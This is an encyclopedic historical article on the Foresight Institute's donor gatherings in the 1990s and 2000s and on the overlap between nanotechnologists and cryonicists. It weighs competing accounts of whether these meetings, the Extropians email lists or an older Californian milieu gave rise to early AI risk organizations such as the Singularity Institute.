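# Foresight Institute gatherings and the origins of early AI risk organizations

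## What the Foresight gatherings were

K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson started the Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit, in 1986 to prepare for molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of programmable molecular machines to build objects atom by atom. The institute held scientific conferences in and around Palo Alto, California, from 1989, and in the 1990s it added weekends for its donors, called Senior Associate Gatherings. These weekends drew nanotechnologists, supporters of cryonics, advocates of prediction markets and people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. Some of the people behind the first AI risk organizations, especially the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (founded in July 2000), belonged to the same social circles. Accounts differ on how much these organizations grew out of the weekends and how much out of the email lists where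 many of the same people already met.

The Foresight Institute grew out of Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, published in the spring of 1986. *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, the institute's history of its first thirty years, describes its purpose as advancing the theme of *Engines of Creation*, which was that coming technologies could greatly improve human life and that there were strategies for getting the benefits without the accidents and abuses. Drexler thought bans would fail because commercial and military competition would bring about the most powerful technologies anyway, and a local ban would only drive the work underground or offshore. So he recommended preparations, including sealed laboratories for dangerous experiments, devices that could make only approved products, open development by a large consortium, and "fact forums" in which impartial juries would settle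 disputed technical questions.

The Foresight Institute now names only Drexler and Peterson as founders, though some accounts also list James C. Bennett, a member of the first board. Many early members came from the L5 Society, a group that campaigned for space colonies, and space settlement remained a popular cause at the gatherings.

### The ideas people came to discuss

**Molecular nanotechnology.** The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in 1959 that very small machines might build things by moving atoms into place. In a 1981 paper, Drexler proposed getting there by redesigning proteins, which already work as molecular machines in living cells, and then using each generation of machines to build a more capable one. The end point in *Engines of Creation* was the assembler, a microscopic device that could build almost anything physical law allows, including copies of itself. Drexler later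 dropped swarms of assemblers in favour of a desktop factory.

Even a small object contains an enormous number of atoms, so one obvious doubt about building things from molecules is speed. *10/21/94 Foresight Gathering* (Vetter, 1994) records the answer Drexler gave to a room of donors. If a robot arm needs about a second to join two halves into something the size of a bread box, smaller arms can join smaller pieces at least as fast, all working at once. A hundred such stages would combine 2^100 molecular fragments into a single object in about 100 seconds. Vetter, a software engineer who had just co-founded a firm to invest in the field, noted that this simplifies a great deal. Nobody has built an assembler, and the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2003 that building one was impossible.

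**Cryonics** is the practice of preserving people at very low temperature after legal death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Revival would require technology that could repair a frozen body, and nanotechnology was a candidate. If disease and injury are atoms in the wrong arrangement, machines that can rearrange atoms inside cells could in principle undo them. According to Foresight's history, the prospect of such medicine gives people who are dying now a reason to be preserved.

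**The Singularity** is a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange to foresee. According to Vetter, Drexler explained the idea in 1994 without mentioning intelligent machines. He said that bacteria had existed for billions of years, mammals for hundreds of millions, and organized technology development for only about a hundred years, and that a curve through such points seems to end in something very abrupt. He then asked who had children under five and said those children would probably go through puberty and the singularity together, which would have put it in the first decade of the 2000s. In this account, the Singularity was an answer to people who asked whether they would live to see nanotechnology.

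*Engines of Creation* discussed AI mostly as an automated engineer. Machines able to place atoms would need designs, and Drexler expected AI systems to produce them. The book left open whether those systems might be conscious.

**Idea futures** was the 1990s name for prediction markets, in which people trade claims that pay out if a stated event happens. Robin Hanson, who devised the scheme, explained it in a passage reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering "Confronting Singularity"* (2000). He guessed that the odds at the time were about 20 to 1 against anyone using cold fusion to produce power by 2020, so a ticket paying one dollar if someone did would cost a little under five cents. New research would move the price. Anyone who bought early and turned out to be right would make a large profit, and everyone else could read the current price as the state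 of informed opinion, as Hanson wanted journalists and policymakers to do.

### Conferences, gatherings and Vision Weekends

Foresight's technical conferences were for researchers. The first ran from 27 to 29 October 1989 with 150 invited participants, according to Foresight Institute's *1989*. The second, in November 1991, was also by invitation only. Over time the series came to look much like other scientific meetings. Steven Chu, a Nobel laureate in physics, gave the keynote at the 1998 conference, according to *6th Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology*. That conference ran in conjunction with a National Science Foundation forum, and its sponsors included Sun Microsystems and the Ford Motor Company.

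The donors' weekends grew out of a different event, the First General Conference on Nanotechnology, which drew more than 200 people to Palo Alto in November 1992. Foresight designed it for entrepreneurs, policymakers, students and investors. Foresight's February 1993 newsletter mentions evenings of group discussion and "action plans", and a plan to hold a general conference every second year. Foresight's list of past conferences doesn't include a second one. A note on the list describes the Senior Associate Gatherings as the later, less formal occasion for a general audience, so they seem to have replaced the general conference.

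The exact start date of the gatherings is uncertain. Foresight's history places them after the 1992 conference, and Vetter's report describes one on 21 October 1994 with over 70 Senior Associates present, so they began between those dates. The donor programme existed by October 1994 and may be older than the gatherings.

Foresight gradually renamed this members' weekend "Vision Weekend". The programme for May 2004, Foresight Institute's *Foresight Vision Weekend* (2004), still has "Annual Senior Associates Gathering" as its second title, and Foresight's history retroactively applies the new name to the May 1999 gathering. By 2008 the weekend had become an "unconference", a meeting whose participants propose the sessions.

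### Who could come, and what they did there

Senior Associates were donors. *Archive of Announcements for May 2-4, 1997, Senior Associate Gathering* (Peterson, 1997) lists the terms for that gathering as a pledge of at least $250 a year for five years to Foresight or to one of two sister organizations, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing and the Center for Constitutional Issues in Technology. The weekend cost another $95, which paid for a reception, two lunches and handouts.

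That meant committing at least $1,250 over the five years, but outsiders could still join. Three days before the 1997 gathering opened, a message from Peterson (1997), *for any Extropy lists/newsgroups*, went out to the Extropians list, the main transhumanist email discussion list of the decade. It invited readers to become members and attend, and to pass the invitation on. In 2000 newcomers could still take out membership and register for the weekend at the same time. Foresight had chosen the guests at its first technical conferences, but these gatherings were open to newcomers who paid.

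The price rose quickly. Foresight Institute (1999) lists a fee of $215, or $265 after 9 April, with meals. For May 2000, the Foresight Institute charged $395 to those who registered by 1 March, then $495, and $595 in the last two weeks. The meetings became more elaborate over the same period.

It also coincided with plans for larger attendance. Foresight Institute's *1999 Foresight Gathering "Group Genius" Weekend* (1999) announced a weekend for 200 people. Foresight Institute (2000) advertised a second gathering that September for 150, and Foresight Institute (2002) again gave 200. These are advertised sizes, and actual attendance may have differed.

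The gatherings were off the record, and Peterson's 1997 announcement ruled out press coverage, but some accounts and materials did become public. Vetter had posted a long account of the 1994 meeting on Usenet, the public discussion system of the early internet. In 2002 Foresight released some of the presentations for the first time and collected links to press stories about a debate, but by 2004 it was again asking for no media write-ups. Historians must rely mainly on schedules, photo captions and the few reports that participants chose to publish. The schedules show what Foresight planned, which may differ from what happened. The 1997 schedule came with a warning that the organizers redesigned these meetings "in real time" to suit whoever attended.

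The format changed over the years. The 1994 gathering had one formal day, which began with talks and then split into two parallel tracks, one on computer security and one on what members could do personally. Several days of looser discussion surrounded it. In 1997 most talks ran for 15 to 45 minutes, with time for discussion after each, and the subjects ranged from a nanotechnology start-up to life extension and "technolibertarianism". Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field of AI and an adviser to Foresight, spoke for an hour on a topic that Peterson could not name beforehand. In the evenings people swam, drank at the bar and formed groups for dinner.

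Facilitated workshops replaced most of the lectures at the 1999 weekend, and the gathering of May 2000, which also had sessions on AI, used them more extensively. Groups of 5 to 50 people each received a question or a scenario. A volunteer in each group wrote down the results and gave them to a production team called the Assembler. Another team, the Brain, decided which later sessions should see them, and a group that received earlier work had to criticize it before adding anything. Foresight expected at least a dozen tracks and had scheduled more than a hundred group sessions in advance. Two people could both attend that weekend and hear almost nothing in common, so the attendance list is little help in working out which ideas a particular person encountered there.

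Much of the gatherings' value lay outside the sessions. Foresight told Senior Associates that they would find contacts for their technical, business and personal goals, and Peterson advised them to bring a résumé if they wanted a new job. In captions to photographs of the 1998 gathering, Foresight mentions a man who had taken a job with a company after meeting its chief executive at an earlier Senior Associate event. It also says there that two entrepreneurs, Marc Arnold and Jim Von Ehr, founded the Feynman Grand Prize at the 1995 gathering. The prize offers $250,000 to whoever first builds both a working nanoscale robot arm and a working nanoscale computing device.

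Foresight Institute's *Announcements for May 29-31, 1998, Senior Associate Gathering* (1998) lists an informal discussion with Drexler for new members at the Friday reception, along with a silent auction and sign-ups for an open-microphone session. According to the photo captions, a new members' session with Drexler and Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, was scheduled for 45 minutes but lasted two hours because nobody would leave.

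### An ordinary weekend: October 1996

Foresight Institute's *1996 Senior Associate Gathering* (1996) is a schedule that the institute kept online as an example of what Senior Associates did at these meetings. It covers 18 to 20 October at the Holiday Inn in Palo Alto, next to Stanford.

The weekend began on Friday with a two-hour reception, where everyone wrote on their badge the year they thought someone would win the Feynman Grand Prize. Unlike in idea futures, no money was bet on these forecasts. Participants revised their guesses at lunch on Saturday and Sunday, and in Sunday's last session they were asked whose had changed and why.

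In Saturday morning's talks, Drexler reviewed Foresight's first ten years, Merkle described computer simulations of molecular machines, and two members summarized recent research. Speakers and audience then argued about whether control software, which was holding back ordinary robots, would hold back nanotechnology too. In the afternoon, teams learned to use molecular modelling software, with Drexler and Merkle among the instructors, and competed in a design contest called the NanoOlympics. While some team members trained, the others made posters about themselves, toured the room and signed the posters of people they wanted to meet.

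Sunday morning's sessions were about persuasion. They covered how to interest high-school students in the field, how to handle the press (Foresight had just quarrelled publicly with *Scientific American*), and how nanotechnology might serve space settlement. Members also discussed which sorts of people "get it". In the afternoon they discussed volunteer projects, including a research database and an effort to add features to the web that would make serious technical debate easier. Then, in a planning exercise, each small group took an imaginary headline from the future, such as a president announcing a crash programme to build an assembler, and worked backwards to explain how it had come about.

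The official business of an ordinary mid-1990s gathering was how to build nanotechnology, how to explain it, and what a volunteer could do about it. Nothing on the schedule was about AI, cryonics or idea futures, though the argument about control software came closest. People may well have discussed all three at lunch or by the pool.

### The main meetings by date

The 1996 gathering was held in autumn along with the technical conferences. Members asked Foresight to separate the two, so most later gatherings took place in April or May. Most of the dates below come from Foresight. The 2001 date comes from the Future of Humanity Institute's *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015), a listing for a talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the 2019 date comes from The Kurzweil Library's *Vision Weekend* (2019).

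| Date | Meeting |
|---|---|
| 27–29 October 1989 | First technical conference |
| November 1991 | Second technical conference |
| 11–14 November 1992 | First General Conference on Nanotechnology |
| October 1993 | Third technical conference |
| 21 October 1994 | Senior Associate Gathering |
| November 1995 | Fourth technical conference; Gathering |
| 18–20 October 1996 | Gathering |
| 2–4 May 1997 | Gathering |
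| 29–31 May 1998 | Gathering |
| 21–23 May 1999 | Gathering, "Group Genius" |
| 19–21 May 2000 | Gathering, "Confronting Singularity" |
| 8–10 September 2000 | Gathering |
| 20–22 April 2001 | Gathering |
| 26–28 April 2002 | Gathering |
| 14–16 May 2004 | Vision Weekend |
| November 2007 | Vision Weekend |
| November 2008 | Vision Weekend, "Convergence08" |
| 16–17 January 2010 | Conference on molecular manufacturing and artificial general intelligence |
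| 25–26 June 2011 | 25th anniversary conference, at Google |
| 7–9 February 2014 | Technical conference, "The Integration Conference" |
| 2–3 November 2019 | Vision Weekend, San Francisco |

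## Three accounts of how much the meetings mattered

The dates show that these people had the chance to influence one another, but writers disagree about what came of it. The dispute centres on the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, founded in July 2000. Foresight presents its meetings as an early home for discussion of advanced AI (the venue account). Several histories of the Singularity Institute give that role to email lists, which would mean that the gatherings brought together people who already knew each other (the email account). A historian and some critics point to a circle of space enthusiasts, cryonicists and libertarian technologists that existed before both the meetings and the lists (the milieu account).

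### The gatherings as a formative venue

The venue account comes mainly from Foresight itself. Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend USA 2026*, the announcement of its fortieth-anniversary weekend, credits the institute with "early platforms for AGI discussions". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The announcement also lists new companies, funding, partnerships, and people finding their next team as practical results of the weekends.

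A meeting can matter by bringing together people who have no other reason to meet. After the 1989 conference, Foresight's newsletter printed a comment that the participants "wouldn't otherwise meet each other easily". In its anniversary history of that conference, Foresight Institute describes protein designers sitting with quantum physicists and computer scientists arguing with chemists. The donors' weekends drew a wider mix of people because they also admitted non-scientists.

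The 1989 programme was also an example of thinking about a dangerous technology before anyone had built it. Merkle spoke about controlling machines that copy themselves. The political scientist Lester Milbrath asked whether society would be wise enough to use nanotechnology responsibly, and the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued for open rather than classified research. AI risk organizations later asked similar questions about AI. In 2001 the Singularity Institute published guidelines on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for AI designed to have and keep goals that benefit humanity. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blogger's copy of the institute's Wikipedia article, calls these guidelines analogous to Foresight's guidelines on nanotechnology safety.

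There is also a small sign that Yudkowsky cared about the gatherings before he had an institute. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (the Singularity Institute's present name), a new version of his paper "Coding a Transhuman AI" came out on 18 May 2000, the day before a gathering opened, "rushed out in time for the Foresight Gathering". He presumably expected useful readers there.

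Foresight's own claim is weaker evidence than any of this. It is one line in an advertisement that also offers sponsorships for up to $25,000, and it gives no dates or participants for the AGI discussions. The institute's *40 Years of Foresight*, the text accompanying an anniversary film, includes machine intelligence among the subjects that a small group took seriously in 1986. *Engines of Creation* only partly supports this, and AI was still not on the gathering's schedule ten years later. If the official sessions shaped thinking about AI risk, they probably did so late.

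### The mailing lists came first

The email account starts with how the founders met. According to *Yudkowsky*, he and Atkins met on the Extropians list, where both had taken part for several years. They founded the institute in Atlanta, about 2,000 miles from Palo Alto, after long discussions about the risks and opportunities of smarter-than-human intelligence. The institute existed mainly online in its early years and moved to Silicon Valley only in February 2005.

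Later writers extend the claim from one organization to a whole movement. Jon Evans's *Extropia's Children Redux* (2023) traces modern thinking about AI to "an obscure 1990s mailing list", along with cryptocurrencies, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and rationalism (here, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well). Evans's *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1* (2022) opens with Yudkowsky joining the list as a gifted teenager. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* describes him finding "his people" there after dropping out of school. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) calls the list "the birthplace of today's transhumanist futurism" (transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits).

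The lists had practical advantages too. They ran all year, whereas Foresight usually held one or at most two gatherings a year. A teenager could join from anywhere, without paying a gathering's fee or travelling to Palo Alto. The order of events also favours the lists. Yudkowsky posted "The Plan to Singularity" to three of them on 1 January 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The first message on SL4, the list he started for discussing superintelligence, went out on 6 February. List members could therefore read his plans months before the gathering opened in May.

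The institute seems to have had some influence on Foresight. *Yudkowsky* describes concern about the Singularity growing among Foresight's supporters while the institute grew, and gives a special-interest group at the spring 2001 gathering as an example. In the email account, the institute came out of the email lists and brought its subject to the gatherings.

But the founders could have met on a list and decided to start an organization elsewhere. The Wikipedia text does not specify where they held their long discussions, which could have taken place by private email, by telephone or in person. Evans's opening leaves part of what Yudkowsky did unexplained, because many people joined the Extropians list and most of them founded nothing.

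### An older milieu behind both

In *California Dreamin'*, the historian W. Patrick McCray follows several overlapping communities that promoted space colonies, nanotechnology and life extension from the 1970s onward. He calls their leading figures "visioneers", people who imagined a whole society changed by a technology and also did the engineering studies, raised the money and sought the publicity to bring it about. People moved from one of these causes to another. Drexler had been a research assistant to Gerard O'Neill, the Princeton physicist who designed space colonies, before he turned to nanotechnology.

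Drexler and Peterson first recruited members for Foresight from the pro-space movement. By 1980 that movement had dozens of groups, which together claimed some 40,000 members. About a third of the groups were in California. Money came from the local software industry. Bennett told McCray that a typical donor was a programmer who had made two or three million dollars when his company went public, and gave a few thousand.

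McCray also credits shared reading, more than any one venue, with holding these people together. They discussed the same books and articles in newsletters, by email and on websites, and he compares these texts to an office water cooler. If he is right, two people could hold the same unusual beliefs because both had read *Engines of Creation*, so a historian who finds the same idea in a Foresight session and a mailing list post can't infer that one produced the other.

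The Observer (1995) reported that the Extropians combined the libertarian ideas of Ayn Rand and Friedrich Hayek with cryonics, nanotechnology and science fiction. Their magazine, *Extropy*, first appeared in 1988, before both the email list and Foresight's first conference.

McCray's essay is not about AI risk, however. It comes closest in discussing the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions of a Singularity. It also gives Drexler an active part in linking the space, nanotechnology and life-extension communities. So it is good evidence for a common background, but it doesn't show that the meetings and lists made no difference.

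The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres give a much more critical account. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies they regard as one overlapping bundle: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices). *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces their paper on how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. The paper traces the values behind that goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that the bundle explains both the billions of dollars going into more powerful AI and the calls to pause its development. If shared values explain these developments, it matters little whether the people who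 held them met in person or by email.

A commenter on *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that overlapping groups of people on the web and in California don't form a coherent movement. The commenter adds that many of them disagree strongly with each other and that the average effective altruist probably doesn't know what cosmism is. This is a fair objection to treating TESCREAL as a single ideology, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that some individuals belonged to several of these groups. The milieu account depends only on that narrower claim.

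Timing is a bigger difficulty. Californian cryonicists froze their first patient in 1967 and O'Neill's followers started the L5 Society in the 1970s, but the Singularity Institute wasn't founded until July 2000, by two men in Atlanta. The background also has no obvious starting point. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) begins by observing that the desire for new capacities is as old as the human species. A cause that old can't explain why the institute was founded when and where it was.

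### Where the accounts disagree

All three accounts can be partly true. A person could grow up reading O'Neill's books, join the Extropians list and then change careers after a conversation at a gathering. But the accounts predict different answers to four questions.

| Question | Venue account | Email account | Milieu account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who introduced whom? | Founders, advisers or donors first met at a gathering | They knew each other by email first | They had several routes to each other, including friends, employers and earlier causes |
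| Where did ideas begin? | In discussion at a gathering, before anyone wrote them down | In list posts, before the sessions on the same subject | In books and magazines older than either |
| Did money or staff follow? | People new to the subject gave or joined soon after a gathering | Donors and staff were already list readers | Donors had already paid for space, cryonics or nanotechnology projects |
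| What would have happened otherwise? | Without the gatherings, the institute would have lacked key people or ideas | Without the gatherings, it would have started anyway | Without either, some other meeting or list would have served |

**Introductions** are the easiest to check, because they have dates. The founders' meeting supports the email account. Peterson does link the two organizations. Foresight Institute's *Christine Peterson* lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) among the organizations she advises. But *Yudkowsky* says she joined MIRI's advisory board in October 2004, so her role there can't help explain its founding.

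It is harder to credit the meetings with new **ideas**. Foresight does have one good example. According to Foresight Institute, someone coined the phrase "open source" at one of the weekly computer security meetings its Los Altos office ran in late 1997. But these were office meetings about software.

Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) provides a rare written trace of informal talk about AI. Two new claims on the gathering's prediction market grew out of a Friday evening discussion of AI and uploading, the proposed transfer of a person's mind into a computer. One claim was that the first intelligence in a computer would be an upload. McCray finds the general idea of uploading in a 1929 book by the scientist J. D. Bernal. The discussion turned a familiar idea into a question that people could bet on, which is a real contribution but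 a smaller one than originating the idea.

**Money and staff** are hard to trace to the gatherings. By 2005 dozens of the Singularity Institute's donors and supporters lived in or near Silicon Valley, which Yudkowsky presents as an advantage of moving there. The institute may have recruited some of them at the gatherings. But Silicon Valley also had many programmers with money and an interest in the future, and many of them read email lists, where they could have learned of the institute. To tell these explanations apart, a historian would need a dated record of a gift from, or a job taken by, someone who first heard of the institute at a gathering.

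**What would have happened otherwise** matters most, but no document can show it directly. McCray gives a sensible partial answer for nanotechnology: without Drexler, thousands of researchers would probably be doing the same work today, but they might call it something else or have a more fragmented research agenda. The Singularity Institute may be a similar case. Without the gatherings, Yudkowsky and Atkins would still have known each other and could still have founded it in Atlanta, perhaps with fewer Californian supporters. It is harder to see how they would have found each other without the Extropians list, although another list might have connected them.

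### How to weigh the evidence

A programme is only a plan, and even a perfect attendance record would show only that two people could have talked.

The lists left far more records than the gatherings did, so a simple count of surviving conversations exaggerates the lists' relative importance. As an invented example, suppose that 20 equally important conversations took place at gatherings and 20 on the lists, and that a list exchange has a 90% chance of surviving in public while a conversation at an off-the-record weekend has a 5% chance. A historian would expect to find 18 conversations from the lists and one from the gatherings, and might conclude that the lists mattered 18 times as much.

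The lack of a record is therefore only weak evidence that a conversation at a gathering did not happen, because most conversations there would have gone unrecorded anyway. If someone says an idea began on the Extropians list, the lack of a surviving post containing it is stronger evidence against the claim. Even so, the list's archives are incomplete. A commenter on *An interactive version of the Extropians mailing list*, a LessWrong post, points to a gap of about a year and a half between the end of one archive and the start of the next. Private email is missing altogether. The poor record of talk at the gatherings is a reason to be uncertain about them, but it does not justify assuming that particular conversations took place.

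Memoirs have the opposite bias. People remember the evening they met someone but forget the years they had spent reading that person's posts. They also choose stories that turned out to matter. For its fortieth year, Foresight Institute has been asking former participants what it made possible for them, for use in an impact report. Someone who attended twice and got nothing out of it has little reason to respond. Praise for the lists has the same weakness, since it often comes from their best-known members and those members' admirers.

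Second-hand chronologies also need checking. *Yudkowsky* dates the founding of the Singularity Institute to 22 July 2000, while the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates it to 27 July. The five-day difference doesn't matter here, but an error of a few weeks could put a post and a gathering in the wrong order. The Wikipedia text also sounds partisan in places, as when it describes the institute as making "yet another strong showing" at the 2003 gathering.

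Documents from the time deserve more trust, especially when their writers couldn't know how things would turn out. In 1995, the Observer's reporter had no reason to exaggerate the Extropians' role in a field that barely existed. Invitations, posts and newsletters from the 1990s have the same advantage, though their writers had other things to promote.

Much of what outsiders can learn about the gatherings comes from guests who wrote about them online, as Vetter did on Usenet in 1994. Those guests were more likely than others to be active on mailing lists, so the surviving reports probably make the gatherings' guests and the mailing lists' members look more alike than they were. Least is known about the guests who never posted anything, possibly including some donors.

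## How nanotechnologists and cryonicists came to share a room

The cryonicists among Foresight's guests left a good written record of their own. The Alcor Life Extension Foundation, a cryonics organization that began in California in 1972, published a magazine whose contributors reported on Foresight's meetings, argued about nanotechnology and interviewed Drexler. Its back issues show that nanotechnologists and cryonicists were in contact by 1985, a year before Foresight existed and four years before its first conference, so the meetings did not bring the leading figures together.

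### The repair problem

Freezing badly damages human cells. *A very cool way to raise the dead* (Mullins, 2000) describes how ice crystals pierce the membranes, water leaves the cells so that their internal scaffolding collapses, and the remaining chemicals become so concentrated that the cells stop working. Alcor replaced a patient's blood with an antifreeze to limit the damage, but nobody knew how to repair the damage that still occurred.

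Cryonicists had thought about how to repair cells long before Drexler published anything. Robert Ettinger, whose 1964 book *The Prospect of Immortality* launched the idea of cryonics, expected machines to do the repairs. In 1969 Jerome White suggested repairing cells with a modified virus, a proposal that Robert Freitas recalls in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. A reading list in Alcor's *Cryonics* (2006) has five works on cell repair by cryonicists that predate Drexler's first paper. None of these writers had a detailed design for the machines.

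Drexler described how he came to cryonics in a 1998 interview with Alcor's *Cryonics*. As a student at MIT he wondered whether high pressure could prevent freezing damage, learned that the pressure itself harms organisms, and gave up on cryonics. Early in 1977 he thought of molecular machines that build more molecular machines. Within a few months he decided that the cryonicists had been right, and he read Ettinger only after that. His first paper on molecular machines, in 1981, included repairing frozen tissue as an application.

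Drexler made the full argument to a life-extension festival at Lake Tahoe on 25 May 1985. *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines* (Drexler, 1985) begins with the size of computers. The wires on a chip were then about 3 microns wide. A mechanical computer could send its signals along rods one molecule thick, about 10,000 times thinner. Shrinking every dimension by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the volume by a factor of 10,000³, or a trillion. A machine with a gigabyte of memory, about as much information as a cell's DNA holds, would then fit into one cubic micron, roughly a thousandth the volume of a human cell.

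A computer that small could direct repairs from inside the cell. For each step of the repair, Drexler pointed to something in nature that already does it. White blood cells travel through tissue and viruses get into cells, so repair machines could reach the damage. Antibodies recognize particular molecules, digestive enzymes take molecules apart, and cells build all their own molecules. These examples are good evidence that each step is physically possible, but weaker evidence that anyone could combine the steps and carry them out across a whole frozen brain.

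The argument also depends on the brain's information surviving. In the 1998 interview, Drexler compared freezing to tearing up and crumpling a printed page, which a patient restorer could put back together, unlike a page that had been burned and its ash scattered. Brian Wowk, a cryonics researcher, also conceded in 2006 that if the damage has erased memory and personality, repair would produce a healthy new person and the original would be gone.

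Merkle took up the argument a few years after Drexler. By January 1990 he was answering technical objections to it in Alcor's magazine, and in September 1992 he put the case to doctors in the journal *Medical Hypotheses* with *The technical feasibility of cryonics*. The paper accepts that current medicine can't reverse freezing damage, but considers whether chemistry and physics would allow any future medicine to repair frozen tissue. That is an easier test, because it leaves out how long the technology would take and whether anyone would pay for it.

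Some cryonicists questioned the reliance on nanotechnology. One reader wrote to Alcor's magazine in 1998 to ask whether nanotechnology had become "the god of cryonicists", and proposed storing patients at a slightly warmer temperature so that their brains would not crack. In the same issue, Joseph Strout, a neuroscience student, warned that repair by tiny machines might be impossible. He preferred to slice and scan the frozen brain and copy the person into an artificial brain.

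### The October 1989 conference

Stanford University's computer science department hosted Foresight's first conference, with the Global Business Network, a consulting firm, as co-sponsor. An earthquake hit the Bay Area ten days before the opening, and the organizers moved every session to a hotel in Palo Alto, according to Foresight Institute. The 150 guests came from three continents and included researchers from IBM, Bell Labs and DuPont. A delegation also came from Japan, whose government had already made molecular engineering a national priority.

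Merkle's report on the conference appeared in Foresight's newsletter in December 1989 and in Alcor's *Cryonics* in January 1990. He wrote that the scientists who spoke on Saturday showed the field was further along than Drexler had predicted in 1986, though still an unknown number of decades from its goal. Tracy Handel of DuPont described a protein her group designed from scratch. Drexler presented a design for an arm less than a micron long that could hold its tip steady to within about 0.04 nanometres, a fraction of the width of an atom.

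Two of the talks were about computing. Norman Margolus of MIT argued that heat and quantum uncertainty restrict how engineers can build computers but don't set a known limit on what computers can do. In principle, reversible computers, which can run their steps backwards, need not use up any fixed amount of energy per operation. Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems then considered what anyone would do with a trillion processors, which he admitted he had trouble imagining. He suggested modelling physical phenomena and the environment so that society could make better decisions.

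Merkle's own talk dealt with machines that copy themselves. Such machines would be cheap, because a factory that can build another factory needs little further investment, but engineers would have to prevent unchecked copying and mutation. *Star Trek* had recently popularized "nanites", tiny robots that evolve into intelligent beings. Merkle thought such evolution very unlikely, because the simplest practical replicators would have rigid designs and depend on special raw materials, so they could not change or live in the wild. He still considered regulation essential, because careless or malicious people might deliberately add dangerous abilities.

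Neither Merkle's report nor Foresight's later history of the conference mentions cryonics, but one of the speakers, Greg Fahy, had a close interest in it. He appeared as a Red Cross researcher and talked about slowing ageing. He was also developing ways to preserve organs at low temperatures without forming ice, and in 1991 he published *"Realistic" Scenario for Nanotechnological Repair of the Frozen Human Brain* in a book from Alcor. Merkle wrote his report for Foresight's readers, which makes his omission easier to explain.

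Elsewhere in the January 1990 issue, Merkle wrote openly as a cryonicist. He had joined Alcor in 1989, though not because of the conference. According to Alcor, he became interested during the 1980s, looked under "cryo" in the phone book and found the American Cryonics Society, whose members kept complaining that Alcor was terrible. *A History of Cryonics* records that the society had existed in the Bay Area under an earlier name since 1969. A nanotechnologist in Palo Alto could therefore find cryonicists locally without Foresight's help.

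### Keeping cryonics in the background

Foresight's programmes included little about cryonics, which is odd given how close the leaders of the two fields were. Drexler's own explanation was the reception his argument had met in the autumn of 1981, when he presented it step by step to brain scientists and doctors at MIT and Harvard. They accepted every abstract point but balked at the medical conclusion. One Harvard professor said he had found a crucial objection but had forgotten what it was.

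By 1985 Drexler had a way around this that he called an "indirect approach". He told the Tahoe audience that people resist when asked whether they want to avoid death. So in his talks to space enthusiasts he discussed rockets, computers and weapons and left out life extension, expecting that listeners who accepted nanotechnology would work out the rest themselves. He said that members of a study group he ran at MIT had done so and become convinced immortalists "as a side effect". He advised the cryonicists to let ordinary worries about the technology attract people and then "reap the resulting harvest of interest in cryonics".

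Drexler wrote *Engines of Creation* so that readers who disliked the cryonics chapter could forget it by the end, and he wrote less and less about applications in his later books. For years he avoided signing up for cryonics so that he could truthfully tell reporters that he hadn't. He signed up only in late 1996, almost twenty years after deciding that it would work. By then, he thought, the core ideas of nanotechnology had been accepted and he no longer needed to play down the stranger ones.

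Russell Cheney, who reviewed Foresight's general conference of November 1992 for Alcor's *Cryonics*, asked Drexler in private why he now put less emphasis on cryonics. Drexler replied that what he had written in *Engines of Creation* was still valid and that no technical criticism had required a change. His reply did not answer the question, and the magazine's readers got no franker explanation until 1998.

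These were Drexler's choices about his own public image, and they don't prove that Foresight had a rule against cryonics. Foresight's technical conferences depended on university chemists and corporate sponsors, so it had an obvious motive to leave the subject out. But Fahy spoke again at the 1992 conference, and Foresight's website at some point included a page, *medical cryostasis*, that describes cryonics as experimental but likely to work. Foresight seems to have avoided advertising cryonics to scientists without hiding it from anyone who looked.

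Some cryonicists wanted respectability too. In the January 1990 issue, Merkle complained about a fellow member's claim that cryonics would overthrow society, and wrote that the legal changes cryonics needed were "quite modest".

### People who worked for both

| Person | In cryonics | At Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Drexler | Spoke at the Tahoe festival, 1985; signed up, late 1996; later on Alcor's scientific advisory board | Co-founder, 1986 |
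| Christine Peterson | Wearing a cryonics tag in a photograph published in 1998 | Co-founder, 1986 |
| Ralph Merkle | Alcor member from 1989; on its board for over eight years by early 2006 | Speaker, 1989; a director by 1998 |
| Greg Fahy | Wrote a brain-repair scenario for Alcor, 1991 | Speaker, 1989 and 1992 |
| Tanya Jones | Running research and training at Alcor, early 1993 | On the staff by 1998 |
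| Fred Chamberlain | Co-founder of Alcor, 1972; its president in early 1999 | Posted a story for guests at the May 2000 gathering |

Merkle seems to have been a director of Alcor and the Foresight Institute at the same time. If his eight years on Alcor's board were continuous, he joined it by early 1998, and Foresight identifies him as one of its directors in a photo caption from May 1998.

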